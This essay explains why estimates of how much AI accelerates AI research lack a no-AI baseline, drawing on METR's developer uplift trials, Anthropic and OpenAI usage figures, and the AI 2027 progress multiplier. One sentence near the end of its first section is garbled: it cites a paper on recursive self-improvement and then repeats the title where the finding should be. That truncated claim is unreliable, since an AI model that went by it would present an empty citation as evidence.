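# The missing no-AI baseline in estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

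## What a claim of acceleration compares

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do much of this work at the frontier, and their staff now use the companies' own AI models to do it. Anyone who claims that AI has sped up AI research is comparing the companies' current rate of progress with another rate, often without saying which. The other rate may be that of a few years ago, or the rate at which the same companies would advance today without AI's help. People have measured the earlier rate, at least roughly, but nobody can measure the hypothetical one.

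*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work of AI research between two roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and decide which ideas deserve computing power ("compute"). Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and build datasets. Their work produces a better recipe for training a model, along with the data the recipe needs. The company then uses a large amount of compute to train a model with that recipe.

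### How researchers score the pace

To compare two rates, researchers need a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress. Three measures are common.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) scores 130 points and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) scores 150. Epoch treats the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 140 to 150 is in theory as impressive as one from 100 to 110, so the pace of progress can be measured in points per year.

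The case for a linear scale comes from the statistical model behind the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores climb on that benchmark, and the function σ keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. The fitted capabilities still rose roughly linearly, both over time and with the logarithm of training compute. That linearity depends on the assumed curve. A curve of another shape could stretch parts of the capability scale and so change the ratio between an early slope and a late one.

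METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as how long the model can work alone. METR uses a logarithmic scale because an exponential curve fits the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does, so doublings per year are the natural measure of pace.

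Whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the time horizon of a company's best model goes from one hour to two in one year, and from two hours to four in the next. The model gained twice as many hours in the second year, but its horizon doubled once in each year, so on METR's scale the company's pace has not changed. The ECI matches this scale reasonably well, since a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the index. Both measures are noisy. METR (2026) put the time horizon's margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models, for which it had begun to run out of hard tasks.

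Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a model can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Researchers express it as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of about sixfold, with a range from no fall at all to fiftyfold. The yearly factors multiply, so this scale is also logarithmic, and doubling algorithmic progress from sixfold a year means thirty-sixfold a year (six times six), not twelvefold. The name is somewhat loose. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, whose best guess is tenfold a year, attributes most of the gain to better training data rather than better algorithms.

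Algorithmic progress covers only part of what the other two measures record, because companies also train each new model with more compute than the last. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that algorithmic progress alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year. If AI doubled algorithmic progress while compute kept growing as before, the total would rise to about 0.85 units a year, roughly one and a half times the original rate. Someone could then truthfully say that AI had doubled the pace of progress, meaning algorithmic progress, even though the ECI was not rising twice as fast.

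### The observed speed-up and the AI acceleration factor

The observed speed-up is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier rate, whatever caused the change. The AI acceleration factor is the present rate divided by the no-AI baseline, which is the rate the laboratory would have had over the same period without AI. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI development, calls this second ratio the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and defines it as the speed of algorithmic progress with AI's help relative to the speed humans would manage on their own.

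A hypothetical laboratory made 1 unit of progress a year before it had AI tools and now makes 2. A unit is the same step in capability anywhere on the scale, such as a fixed number of ECI points. The observed speed-up is 2 ÷ 1 = 2.0, but this ratio doesn't show how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

The two ratios stand in a simple relation:

observed speed-up = AI acceleration factor × (no-AI baseline ÷ earlier rate)

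The term in brackets is the change in pace that would have happened without AI. It equals 1 only if the laboratory's no-AI rate would have stayed at its earlier value of 1 unit a year. In that case the two ratios are the same, and AI has doubled the laboratory's progress.

But laboratories change in other ways while they adopt AI. Suppose this one has also hired researchers and bought chips, and would now be making 1.6 units a year without AI. The AI acceleration factor is then 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, and AI accounts for 0.4 of the 2 units. Or suppose the easy discoveries have run out, so that without AI the laboratory would have slowed to 0.8 units a year. The factor is then 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5, and AI accounts for 1.2 units, which is more than the whole increase. The observed speed-up is 2.0 in both cases, and an outsider couldn't tell from the laboratory's record of progress which one had happened.

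Real trends also lack a no-AI baseline. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that the arrival of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) may largely explain. Human researchers could have made that advance with or without AI assistance. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Benchmarks measure the present rate of progress but not the rate without AI, and the speedup is the first divided by the second.

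### Time saved, researcher uplift and the pace of progress

Much of the evidence that people offer for acceleration is about the work of individual researchers rather than either ratio. That work involves two more quantities, both distinct from the pace of progress.

The simplest measure is time saved on a task. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, a machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Researcher uplift is broader. It is how many times more research output a person produces with AI than without it, across their whole job. The pace of progress describes a whole laboratory and is measured by the ECI or time horizon of the models it builds. AI can save a very large share of the time on a task while hardly changing the pace of progress, because the task may fill only a small part of a researcher's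 week and research also has to wait for experiments to run.

Speeding up one task produces a smaller gain in a researcher's total output. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and a tool makes that part ten times faster, the week's work takes 60% + 4% = 64% of a week, so the researcher can produce about 1.6 times as much. If the tool wrote code instantly, the figure would still be only about 1.7. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's AI produced so much code that human review became the constraint.

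Extra output may also be worth less than existing output. In an analysis of uplift at Anthropic, METR (2026) considered the possibility that AI makes people more than twenty times faster at writing low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that this code has only 5% to 20% of the value of ordinary code. At 5%, writing twenty times as much code produces the same total value as writing ordinary code at the original speed.

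A laboratory also speeds up less than its individual researchers do, because research depends on more than labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews in which AI researchers imagined that every employee had been replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, a 900-fold increase in mental work. The researchers expected compute for experiments to hold progress back even then, although they also thought that so much labour could get considerably more out of each experiment.

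Figures from Anthropic show how widely measures of AI acceleration can differ within one company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an eightfold rise between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 in the lines of code that the average Anthropic engineer merged per day. It also cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own uplift at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. METR notes that Anthropic claimed an uplift "well short of" twofold for R&D as a whole. These figures do not contradict one another because they measure different things, and the eightfold figure would need at least two conversions before it could describe the speed of AI progress.

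Anthropic has estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times their current uplift to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate, and predicts that if researchers worked about 40 times faster, progress would much more than double. The main disagreement is over how strongly progress responds to labour when compute is held fixed.

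### Why the missing rate matters

This care matters because of a possible feedback loop, in which AI improves AI research and the research produces better AI. Toner and colleagues point out that faster progress would leave researchers, executives and policymakers less time to notice and respond to new capabilities. Anthropic has made a doubling of the pace of progress one of its safety thresholds.

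Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute. The condition about outside inputs separates the loop from ordinary expansion. If the invented laboratory went from 1 unit a year to 2 by hiring people and buying chips, its pace will stop rising soon after the hiring and buying stop. If AI tools caused the increase, each better model may help to produce the next one sooner, and the pace could keep rising with the same staff and chips.

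They roughly calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They then spread the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the much later Claude Opus 4.8, and get about 9% per point. That is below the threshold even with a generous figure for uplift, though they believe the return is growing. The calculation has the same problem it is meant to address, because the staff who reported a fourfold uplift were guessing what they would have produced without AI.

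A feedback loop of this kind would show in the AI acceleration factor, which should climb as the models improve. The observed speed-up is a poor guide to it in both directions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper of 2026, finds that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026)

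## How the comparison group disappeared

The most direct way to find out what AI contributes is to have some people work without it and compare them with people who use it. METR did this in early 2025. When it tried again later that year, so many developers were reluctant to give up their AI tools that METR stopped trusting the results. By the following spring, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic.

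### METR's trial of early 2025

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised controlled trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes the set-up. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, on large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

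Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The trial worked because the same developers were willing to do some tasks with AI and some without, assigned at random. It also showed why developers' own impressions are a poor substitute for a no-AI comparison. But it covered only 16 developers using tools that are now old, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates that if the effect varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeated trials might find anything from 55% less time to 193% more.

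### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 repositories (each holding one project's code) and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly assigned it to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long it took.

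AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. The returning developers seemed to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it, although both intervals include a possible slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

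A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the research but also really liked using AI. Developers who decline to take part tend to be those who expect the most from AI, so the trial probably misses some of the largest gains.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour, saving 26% of the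 time overall. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the reluctance came mostly from higher expectations of AI, but that the lower rate probably contributed. METR is considering better pay, along with shorter and more intensive experiments. In a repeat of the trial, better pay could bring back people who left over money, but those who left because they had come to rely on AI may ask for more with each new model.

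Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had disallowed AI, and one finished none of the tasks where it was disallowed. Unfinished tasks have no completion time, so if developers abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining times understate how long the work takes without AI, and AI seems to save less time than it does. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

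Agents make even the finished tasks hard to time. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, and developers often worked on something unrelated while they waited for it. If an agent takes an hour to do a task and the developer spends 40 minutes of that on other work, the task takes an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. The apparent benefit of AI therefore depends heavily on which figure the developer reports. This way of working is now normal at OpenAI. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

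METR (2026) concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on how much AI sped up these developers. It thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. Selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI. Treating the estimates as lower bounds also assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial, they were wrong about the average effect, though they may still have been right about which tasks would benefit most.

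The comparison may also be biased in the other direction. *Cyborg evals* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who have grown used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before it existed. If so, the no-AI times are longer than they would have been for engineers before AI, and the comparison overstates the speedup.

### Comparing one model with another

*Cyborg evals* proposes dropping the no-AI group and comparing people who use the current AI model with people who use the next one. METR has since tried something similar in a pilot, described in its research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants each had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic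 models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

With a fixed task, developers cannot hold back the tasks they would hate to do by hand, and nobody has to work without AI. But the pilot has no baseline without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people *u* times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them about 1.8 × *u* times as fast, but the pilot does not measure *u*. METR could link such comparisons from each model to the next, but it would still need to compare the first model with working without AI.

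Another option is to estimate how long the work would take without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would have taken an engineer 80 hours in 2022 without AI. An engineer with the latest tools is then timed on the same task. Timing fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost only roughly $10,000 for every new model. But the no-AI time is a judgement, and any error in it changes the estimated speed-up. If the interpreter would really have taken 40 hours, the true speed-up is half the reported one. Epoch AI had the same difficulty when it studied the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because it had a record of the work but no figure for how long an engineer would have taken without AI. METR has also turned to indirect evidence, including a survey and an analysis of coding transcripts, which METR (2026) treats as giving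 only a soft upper bound on uplift.

### When AI use spread through Anthropic

METR studied developers working on open-source software, but the missing no-AI baseline is for work inside AI laboratories. At Anthropic, the share of merged code that Claude writes shows roughly when the shift to working with AI happened. Anthropic says this share was in the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and was more than 80% in May 2026.

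The later figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably an undercount, because the attribution has gaps and ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated a share of 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

These percentages show when AI use spread but don't measure how much faster the work became, and the rise in code per person has a similar weakness. The percentages suggest that Anthropic's engineers last wrote nearly all their own code around the start of 2025, just as METR was beginning its first trial. Even then, by Anthropic's account, staff were already using chatbots to generate short snippets, which they copied into their text editors. Any comparison that starts later begins with staff who have already changed how they work.

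### Substitutes for a control group

A rival laboratory can't provide a no-AI comparison either, because rivals also use AI heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. If AI makes one laboratory 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be and an otherwise identical rival 1.4 times as fast, the first will be only 7% faster than the second, although AI has sped it up by 50%. Real laboratories also differ in staff, chips and research plans, and any of those differences could easily outweigh 7%.

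Universities generally do not build frontier models, so they have no comparable rate of progress. Their researchers can also buy the same tools, and adoption is spreading well beyond the laboratories. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-hosting site, has more than doubled since late 2025. Some programmers still work without agents. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved changes to code) at only about 4%. But few of those programmers do frontier AI research, and *Cyborg evals* describes professional engineers "untouched by AI" as hard to find and unrepresentative. It suggests that competitive programmers still do much of their work without AI, but their problems look very different from professional software tasks.

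The remaining comparison group is the slow adopters within a single laboratory, who share its chips, codebase and plans with the heavy users. Usage varies widely even there. At OpenAI, the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day in October, almost ten times the median. But people choose how much AI to use partly according to their work. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involve writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Someone who writes serving code may use agents less because they help less, so comparing that person's output with a heavy user's would mix the effect of AI with the difference between two jobs. The comparison could also overstate AI's effect if the most productive researchers adopt it first, or understate its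 effect on everyone else if experts avoid it because they know their code so well.

A laboratory could remove this self-selection by assigning AI tools at random, but it would have to withhold tools that its researchers value highly. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of their team's headcount.

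Even random assignment within a laboratory would not stop spillover, the effect that AI has on people who don't use it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. An employee who never opened Claude could still benefit from code that it had checked or repaired, a dataset that a colleague had cleaned with AI, or a training method that a colleague had found with AI's help.

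Suppose a researcher who doesn't use AI would produce 1 unit of work a month if no one else in the lab used it either, and that colleagues who use AI produce 2. If those colleagues' tools and fixes raise the non-user's output to 1.3 units, comparing the two groups gives a speedup of 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5, when the true factor is 2. Spillover can also lower the non-user's output. If the non-user spends days reviewing code that other people's agents wrote and produces only 0.8 units, the same comparison gives 2.5.

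METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does not use a control group for its main estimate, even though METR had access to internal data and staff. It compares Anthropic's pace with the company's own pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

### What a perfect trial would leave out

Even if a laboratory assigned tasks at random, every researcher complied, and no AI-made code or data reached the no-AI group, the laboratory would learn only how AI changes the time a task takes. It would still not know the researcher uplift or its own pace of progress.

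The answer would also depend on which tasks went into the trial, because AI changes what people choose to work on. METR (2026) distinguishes "old tasks", which filled a typical day before AI was available, from "new tasks", which fill a typical day now. It gives reasons to expect that:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

People shift towards tasks that AI speeds up. The time saved on their current tasks therefore tends to overstate the gain in value, while the time saved on the tasks they did before AI leaves out the benefit of switching. Two flawless trials could produce different results because one used a task list from 2021 and the other used one from 2026.

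Gains also shrink between the task and the finished product. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study by MIT and Wharton School researchers of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Agents that edit code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers blame the gap on "human bottlenecks" in the later stages of the work.

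A trial of individual tasks would also miss how computing power limits a whole laboratory. For example, ten researchers might each prepare ten experiments a week and share a cluster of chips that can run 110. If AI doubles the number each can prepare, a trial that gives it to one researcher will correctly show a doubling of that person's output, because the cluster has room for ten more experiments. If the laboratory gives AI to all ten, they will prepare 200 experiments a week, but the cluster will still run only 110, which is 10% more than the laboratory completed before.

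## Which world without AI is meant

An estimate of the no-AI baseline for a whole laboratory needs a rule about what the laboratory may use, just as a trial needs one for its no-AI group. "Without AI" can describe at least four worlds. Each row of the table below gives the rate of progress an invented laboratory would have in one of them. At present, this laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year.

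| World | What happens in it | Rate | AI acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The laboratory switches off its AI tools tomorrow and carries on with today's staff, code and plans | 50 | 2.0 |
| Never adopted | The laboratory never had AI tools, and hired, trained and organised its staff to work without them | 80 | 1.25 |
| Frozen tools | Staff use the tools that existed at a chosen date, such as the end of 2022 or 2024, and nothing newer | 90 | 1.11 |
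| Previous model | Staff lose only the newest model and go back to the one before it | 95 | 1.05 |

AI has doubled this laboratory's progress compared with withdrawal, but not compared with any of the other worlds. Better measurement would not settle a disagreement between people who use different comparisons, because the laboratory and its record are the same in every row. The no-AI baseline is closest to the world in which the laboratory never adopted AI.

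The factors multiply, so you can convert one into another. If the laboratory would make 80 units with no AI tools and 90 with the tools of 2024, the older tools make it 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125 times as fast. Multiplying that by the 1.11 for newer tools gives 1.25 again. When a company releases models often, a comparison with the previous model shows only a small speedup, but these speedups compound. Five releases that each speed up research by 5% speed it up by 28% together.

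### If the tools vanished tomorrow

The easiest world to picture is one where AI is withdrawn from today's laboratory, since its people, code and chips already exist. This baseline tends to exaggerate AI's contribution because the laboratory's work is now organized around the tools. Staff who have stopped writing code by hand would be slow at first, and they would have to take over some code that only agents had ever maintained. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to find errors. They are worried about oversight, but the same loss would slow down anyone who had to do the work without AI again.

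The laboratory may also have lost some of the human help that researchers relied on before agents. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026, that one team stopped its sessions, and that staff find agents very good at this kind of troubleshooting. If the agents were taken away, a researcher with a broken experiment might have no session to go to, whereas a laboratory that had never had agents would probably still be holding them.

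The no-AI baseline also depends on how people divide their time. In an analysis that reflects one researcher's opinion, METR models staff at Anthropic who spent half their time on code before AI. In one case, agents make coding about 23 times as fast, other work becomes the bottleneck, and staff cut coding to 17% of their time. Each person's output rises 2.75-fold. If the agents then vanished and staff kept the new schedule, output would drop, by the same formula, to about 57% of its level before AI, because they would write very little code. Compared with that baseline, the uplift would appear to be 4.8-fold. Once staff went back to coding for half their time, it would be 2.75-fold again.

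A withdrawal baseline therefore needs a stated period. The invented laboratory might work at a rate of 30 in the first month, average 50 over the first year, and climb towards 80 as staff relearned old skills and the company hired more people. The AI acceleration factor would fall from 3.3 towards 1.25.

However, a laboratory that loses its AI tools tomorrow keeps the code, datasets and training methods that AI has already helped to make. If the benefit of keeping these outweighs the disruption, withdrawal would understate what AI had contributed.

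### If the laboratory had never had them

The never-adopted rate is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the laboratory would have done over several years without AI. It might have hired more engineers, trained them differently and chosen projects that needed less code. It never made those decisions, so it has no record of how well they would have worked.

Whoever makes the estimate also has to decide whether only the laboratory being studied lacks AI tools or everyone does. If only that laboratory lacked them, it could still learn from what its rivals discovered with AI's help, but some of those discoveries would come later if no laboratory had the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents, so in a world without such tools they would have earned less and probably bought fewer chips. An estimate that leaves their revenue unchanged assumes that they still sell agents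 to others but don't use them themselves.

People's memories of working without AI help somewhat. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and had used AI to program for 19 months and agents for seven months. The average respondent therefore had about ten years of programming without AI to remember, though on smaller projects and with older methods than today's. People entering the profession now will have no such memories.

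### What counts as AI assistance

Each of the four worlds must also specify which uses of AI it excludes. No one can remove AI from AI research completely, because researchers study AI models. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* allows AI only a "static role" in its world without AI. Researchers can still run experiments on AI models, train models on AI-generated data, and distil models (train one model on another's outputs). They cannot use AI to think up, prioritise or implement experiments, or to improve the training process.

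This rule clearly forbids coding agents. It also forbids autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types, because autocomplete helps to implement experiments. But programmers already had AI autocomplete by the end of 2022, so a baseline with AI frozen at that date includes it. Including it probably makes little difference, since programmers who use autocomplete still write most of the code themselves.

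AI-written training data is a harder case and may matter much more. AI 2027 keeps it in the baseline. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, instead list it with coding and analysing papers among the ways companies already use AI to accelerate research. They also count better training data as an improvement in AI software, so a laboratory that gets better data from AI has made progress with AI's help.

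AI 2027 aims to count only gains in activities like those that human researchers do now. This does not clearly exclude producing training data, because people do that too. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company pays billions of dollars to people who record themselves solving long tasks. The case for keeping AI-written data in the baseline is more practical, because removing it would mean guessing how much data people could have written instead, how good it would have been, and what the laboratory would have given up to pay for it.

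AI graders raise the same difficulty. A grader is a model that scores another model's answers during training so that the good ones can be rewarded. Human raters have done this job too. A better grader can help produce a better model, which can then become the next grader, even though the grader's role seems static because its job stays the same. If the baseline includes the improved graders, the AI acceleration factor leaves out this feedback loop, which is one of the ways AI improves AI.

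Suppose the invented laboratory's never-adopted rate of 80 is its rate without agents or autocomplete but with AI-written data and AI graders. Removing the data might lower the baseline to 65, and removing the graders as well might lower it to 55. The factor would rise from 1.25 to 1.54 and then to 1.82, even though the laboratory would still work the same way.

### What happens to the chips and the money

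Agents use resources that a laboratory could use for something else. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A no-AI baseline that leaves the agents' chips idle is too low if the laboratory would have used them for experiments.

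Events at OpenAI that month suggest a laboratory quickly finds other uses for spare chips. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, the chips allocated to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of that drop. Those chips moved from one kind of training to another, so this is only indirect evidence of how a laboratory would reuse the chips that now run agents.

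If agents used 10% of the invented laboratory's research chips, returning those chips to experiments would increase the compute for experiments by 11%. That might raise the never-adopted rate from 80 to 84 and lower the factor from 1.25 to 1.19.

The money could also have paid for staff. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million, which might well have paid for another researcher. But list prices probably overstate what it costs OpenAI to run its own models, and a company with the money cannot always find good researchers to hire.

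Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track their researcher headcount, how they distribute their compute, and the capital share of their R&D spending. If spending on agents rose while hiring slowed, these records would show roughly when a company's actual headcount stopped being a good guide to the staff it would otherwise have had. They could not show what the company would have done without AI.

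Holding staff and chips at their actual levels gives an estimate of what the tools add to them. If the laboratory is instead allowed to spend the money and chips differently, the estimate is of how much better the tools are than the next-best use of those resources. This second estimate is normally smaller. It also better fits a world in which the laboratory never adopted agents, because it would have spent the agents' budget on something else.

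### The AI 2027 progress multiplier

AI 2027's "AI R&D progress multiplier" is one of the most fully specified versions of the AI acceleration factor. It compares two versions of a leading AI project, one whose staff use AI as normal and one whose staff may not use it to speed up algorithmic progress. Neither may increase its compute by much, and the forecasters suggest a limit of about 1%. If the restricted version needs N weeks to make as much progress as the other makes in one, the multiplier is N.

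In the AI 2027 scenario, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026. It describes the pace of algorithmic progress rather than researcher uplift, because it includes the whole research process, even time spent waiting for experiments. The forecasters attribute about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growing compute. If progress from compute continued at the same rate, a multiplier of 1.5 would make overall progress about 1.25 times as fast.

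The multiplier is also relative to the pace of human researchers. Suppose they would halve the cost of training a given model every year. A multiplier of 100 would mean halving it every 3.65 days, but only for a few weeks, because the project would then reach the diminishing returns and physical limits that human researchers would have met after five or ten years. AI might also make discoveries that humans never could. No amount of human research time would then be enough to match its progress, so the multiplier would be infinite. The forecasters admit that they are not sure how to deal with this.

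AI 2027 sets staff and compute in the world without AI at the levels they would have reached if past growth had continued without automation. It assumes that any extra researchers get time to adapt to the company. It uses projected rather than actual staff because otherwise the speedup factor could rise when a company dismissed people whose work AI had taken over, even if the AI had not improved. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 units of research with AI, and its 1,000 researchers would produce 50 without it, which gives a factor of 2.0. If the laboratory dismisses half of them and still produces 100 units, the remaining 500 might produce only 35 without AI, which would raise the factor to 2.9.

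To prevent such jumps, the forecasters base every company's multiplier on the projected staff and chips of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in their scenario. This lets them compare AI systems across companies but makes the multiplier less relevant to any real company. They call it the least bad solution they have found.

The reference date is less clear. In the scenario, the forecasters compare progress with AI to progress "without AI usage". The *Takeoff Forecast* compares it to progress with "no post-2024 AIs", so researchers would still have every AI released by the end of 2024. Under this second definition, the multiplier is a frozen-tools factor for staff who have had time to adapt.

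In an online exchange about the scenario, a critic argued that the forecasters were underestimating how much AI already sped up research. Their website gave a multiplier of 1.05 for December 2024, while a late-2024 survey of four frontier researchers had produced a median of 1.15. One of the forecasters noticed that the survey's baseline allowed only AI from before 2023, while the baseline for the website's figures, as far as the forecaster could recall, allowed AI from before 2024.

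The critic asked why the baseline was not "no AI help", which most readers would assume the figures meant. The forecaster answered that a recent baseline is easier for people to imagine and more convenient for modelling future speed-ups. The forecaster also doubted that many readers were confused in a way that mattered.

The different dates probably explain only part of the gap. A speedup of 1.15 over the older tools is consistent with 1.05 over the newer ones only if the AI released in 2023 sped up research by about 10% on its own, and the forecaster did not think AI had been particularly useful that year. The forecaster also suspected that the researchers had not allowed enough for the difference between faster work and faster progress, which would make their figures too high whichever date they meant.

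### Matching the definition to the question

People who report how much AI raises their productivity often have to choose for themselves which world without AI to compare against. When Anthropic staff reported a 50% productivity boost, readers could not tell from the percentage alone what the staff were comparing their work with. Redwood Research finds Anthropic's later fourfold figure similarly unclear. It suggests the figure could mean that Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI assistance if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour they work now, with no loss of productivity. Like withdrawal, this reading takes AI away from today's staff, and it measures AI's benefit by the extra hours needed to make up for the loss.

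In its survey, METR asked how many months people would have needed to deliver work as valuable as last month's if they "had not had access to AI". Some respondents may have pictured losing their tools for a month, and others a career without them. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. That wording excludes the never-adopted world, where the respondent would have learned different skills.

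Withdrawal is the right comparison for a company planning for an outage or security problem that forces it to switch off its agents. The lost habits and the code that nobody understands are among the problems it has to prepare for. Those problems should not count in a claim about how much AI has contributed to progress over several years. For that claim, the right comparison is the never-adopted world, though it is hard to estimate.

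A company that wants to follow AI's contribution from year to year could use frozen tools, as long as it keeps the freeze date fixed. If it moves the date forward every year, the factor might stay at 1.1 while AI's total contribution keeps growing. Comparing with the previous model suits a narrower decision, such as whether to give researchers a new model that carries extra security risks. METR made this kind of comparison in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, though for a single task rather than a laboratory's pace.

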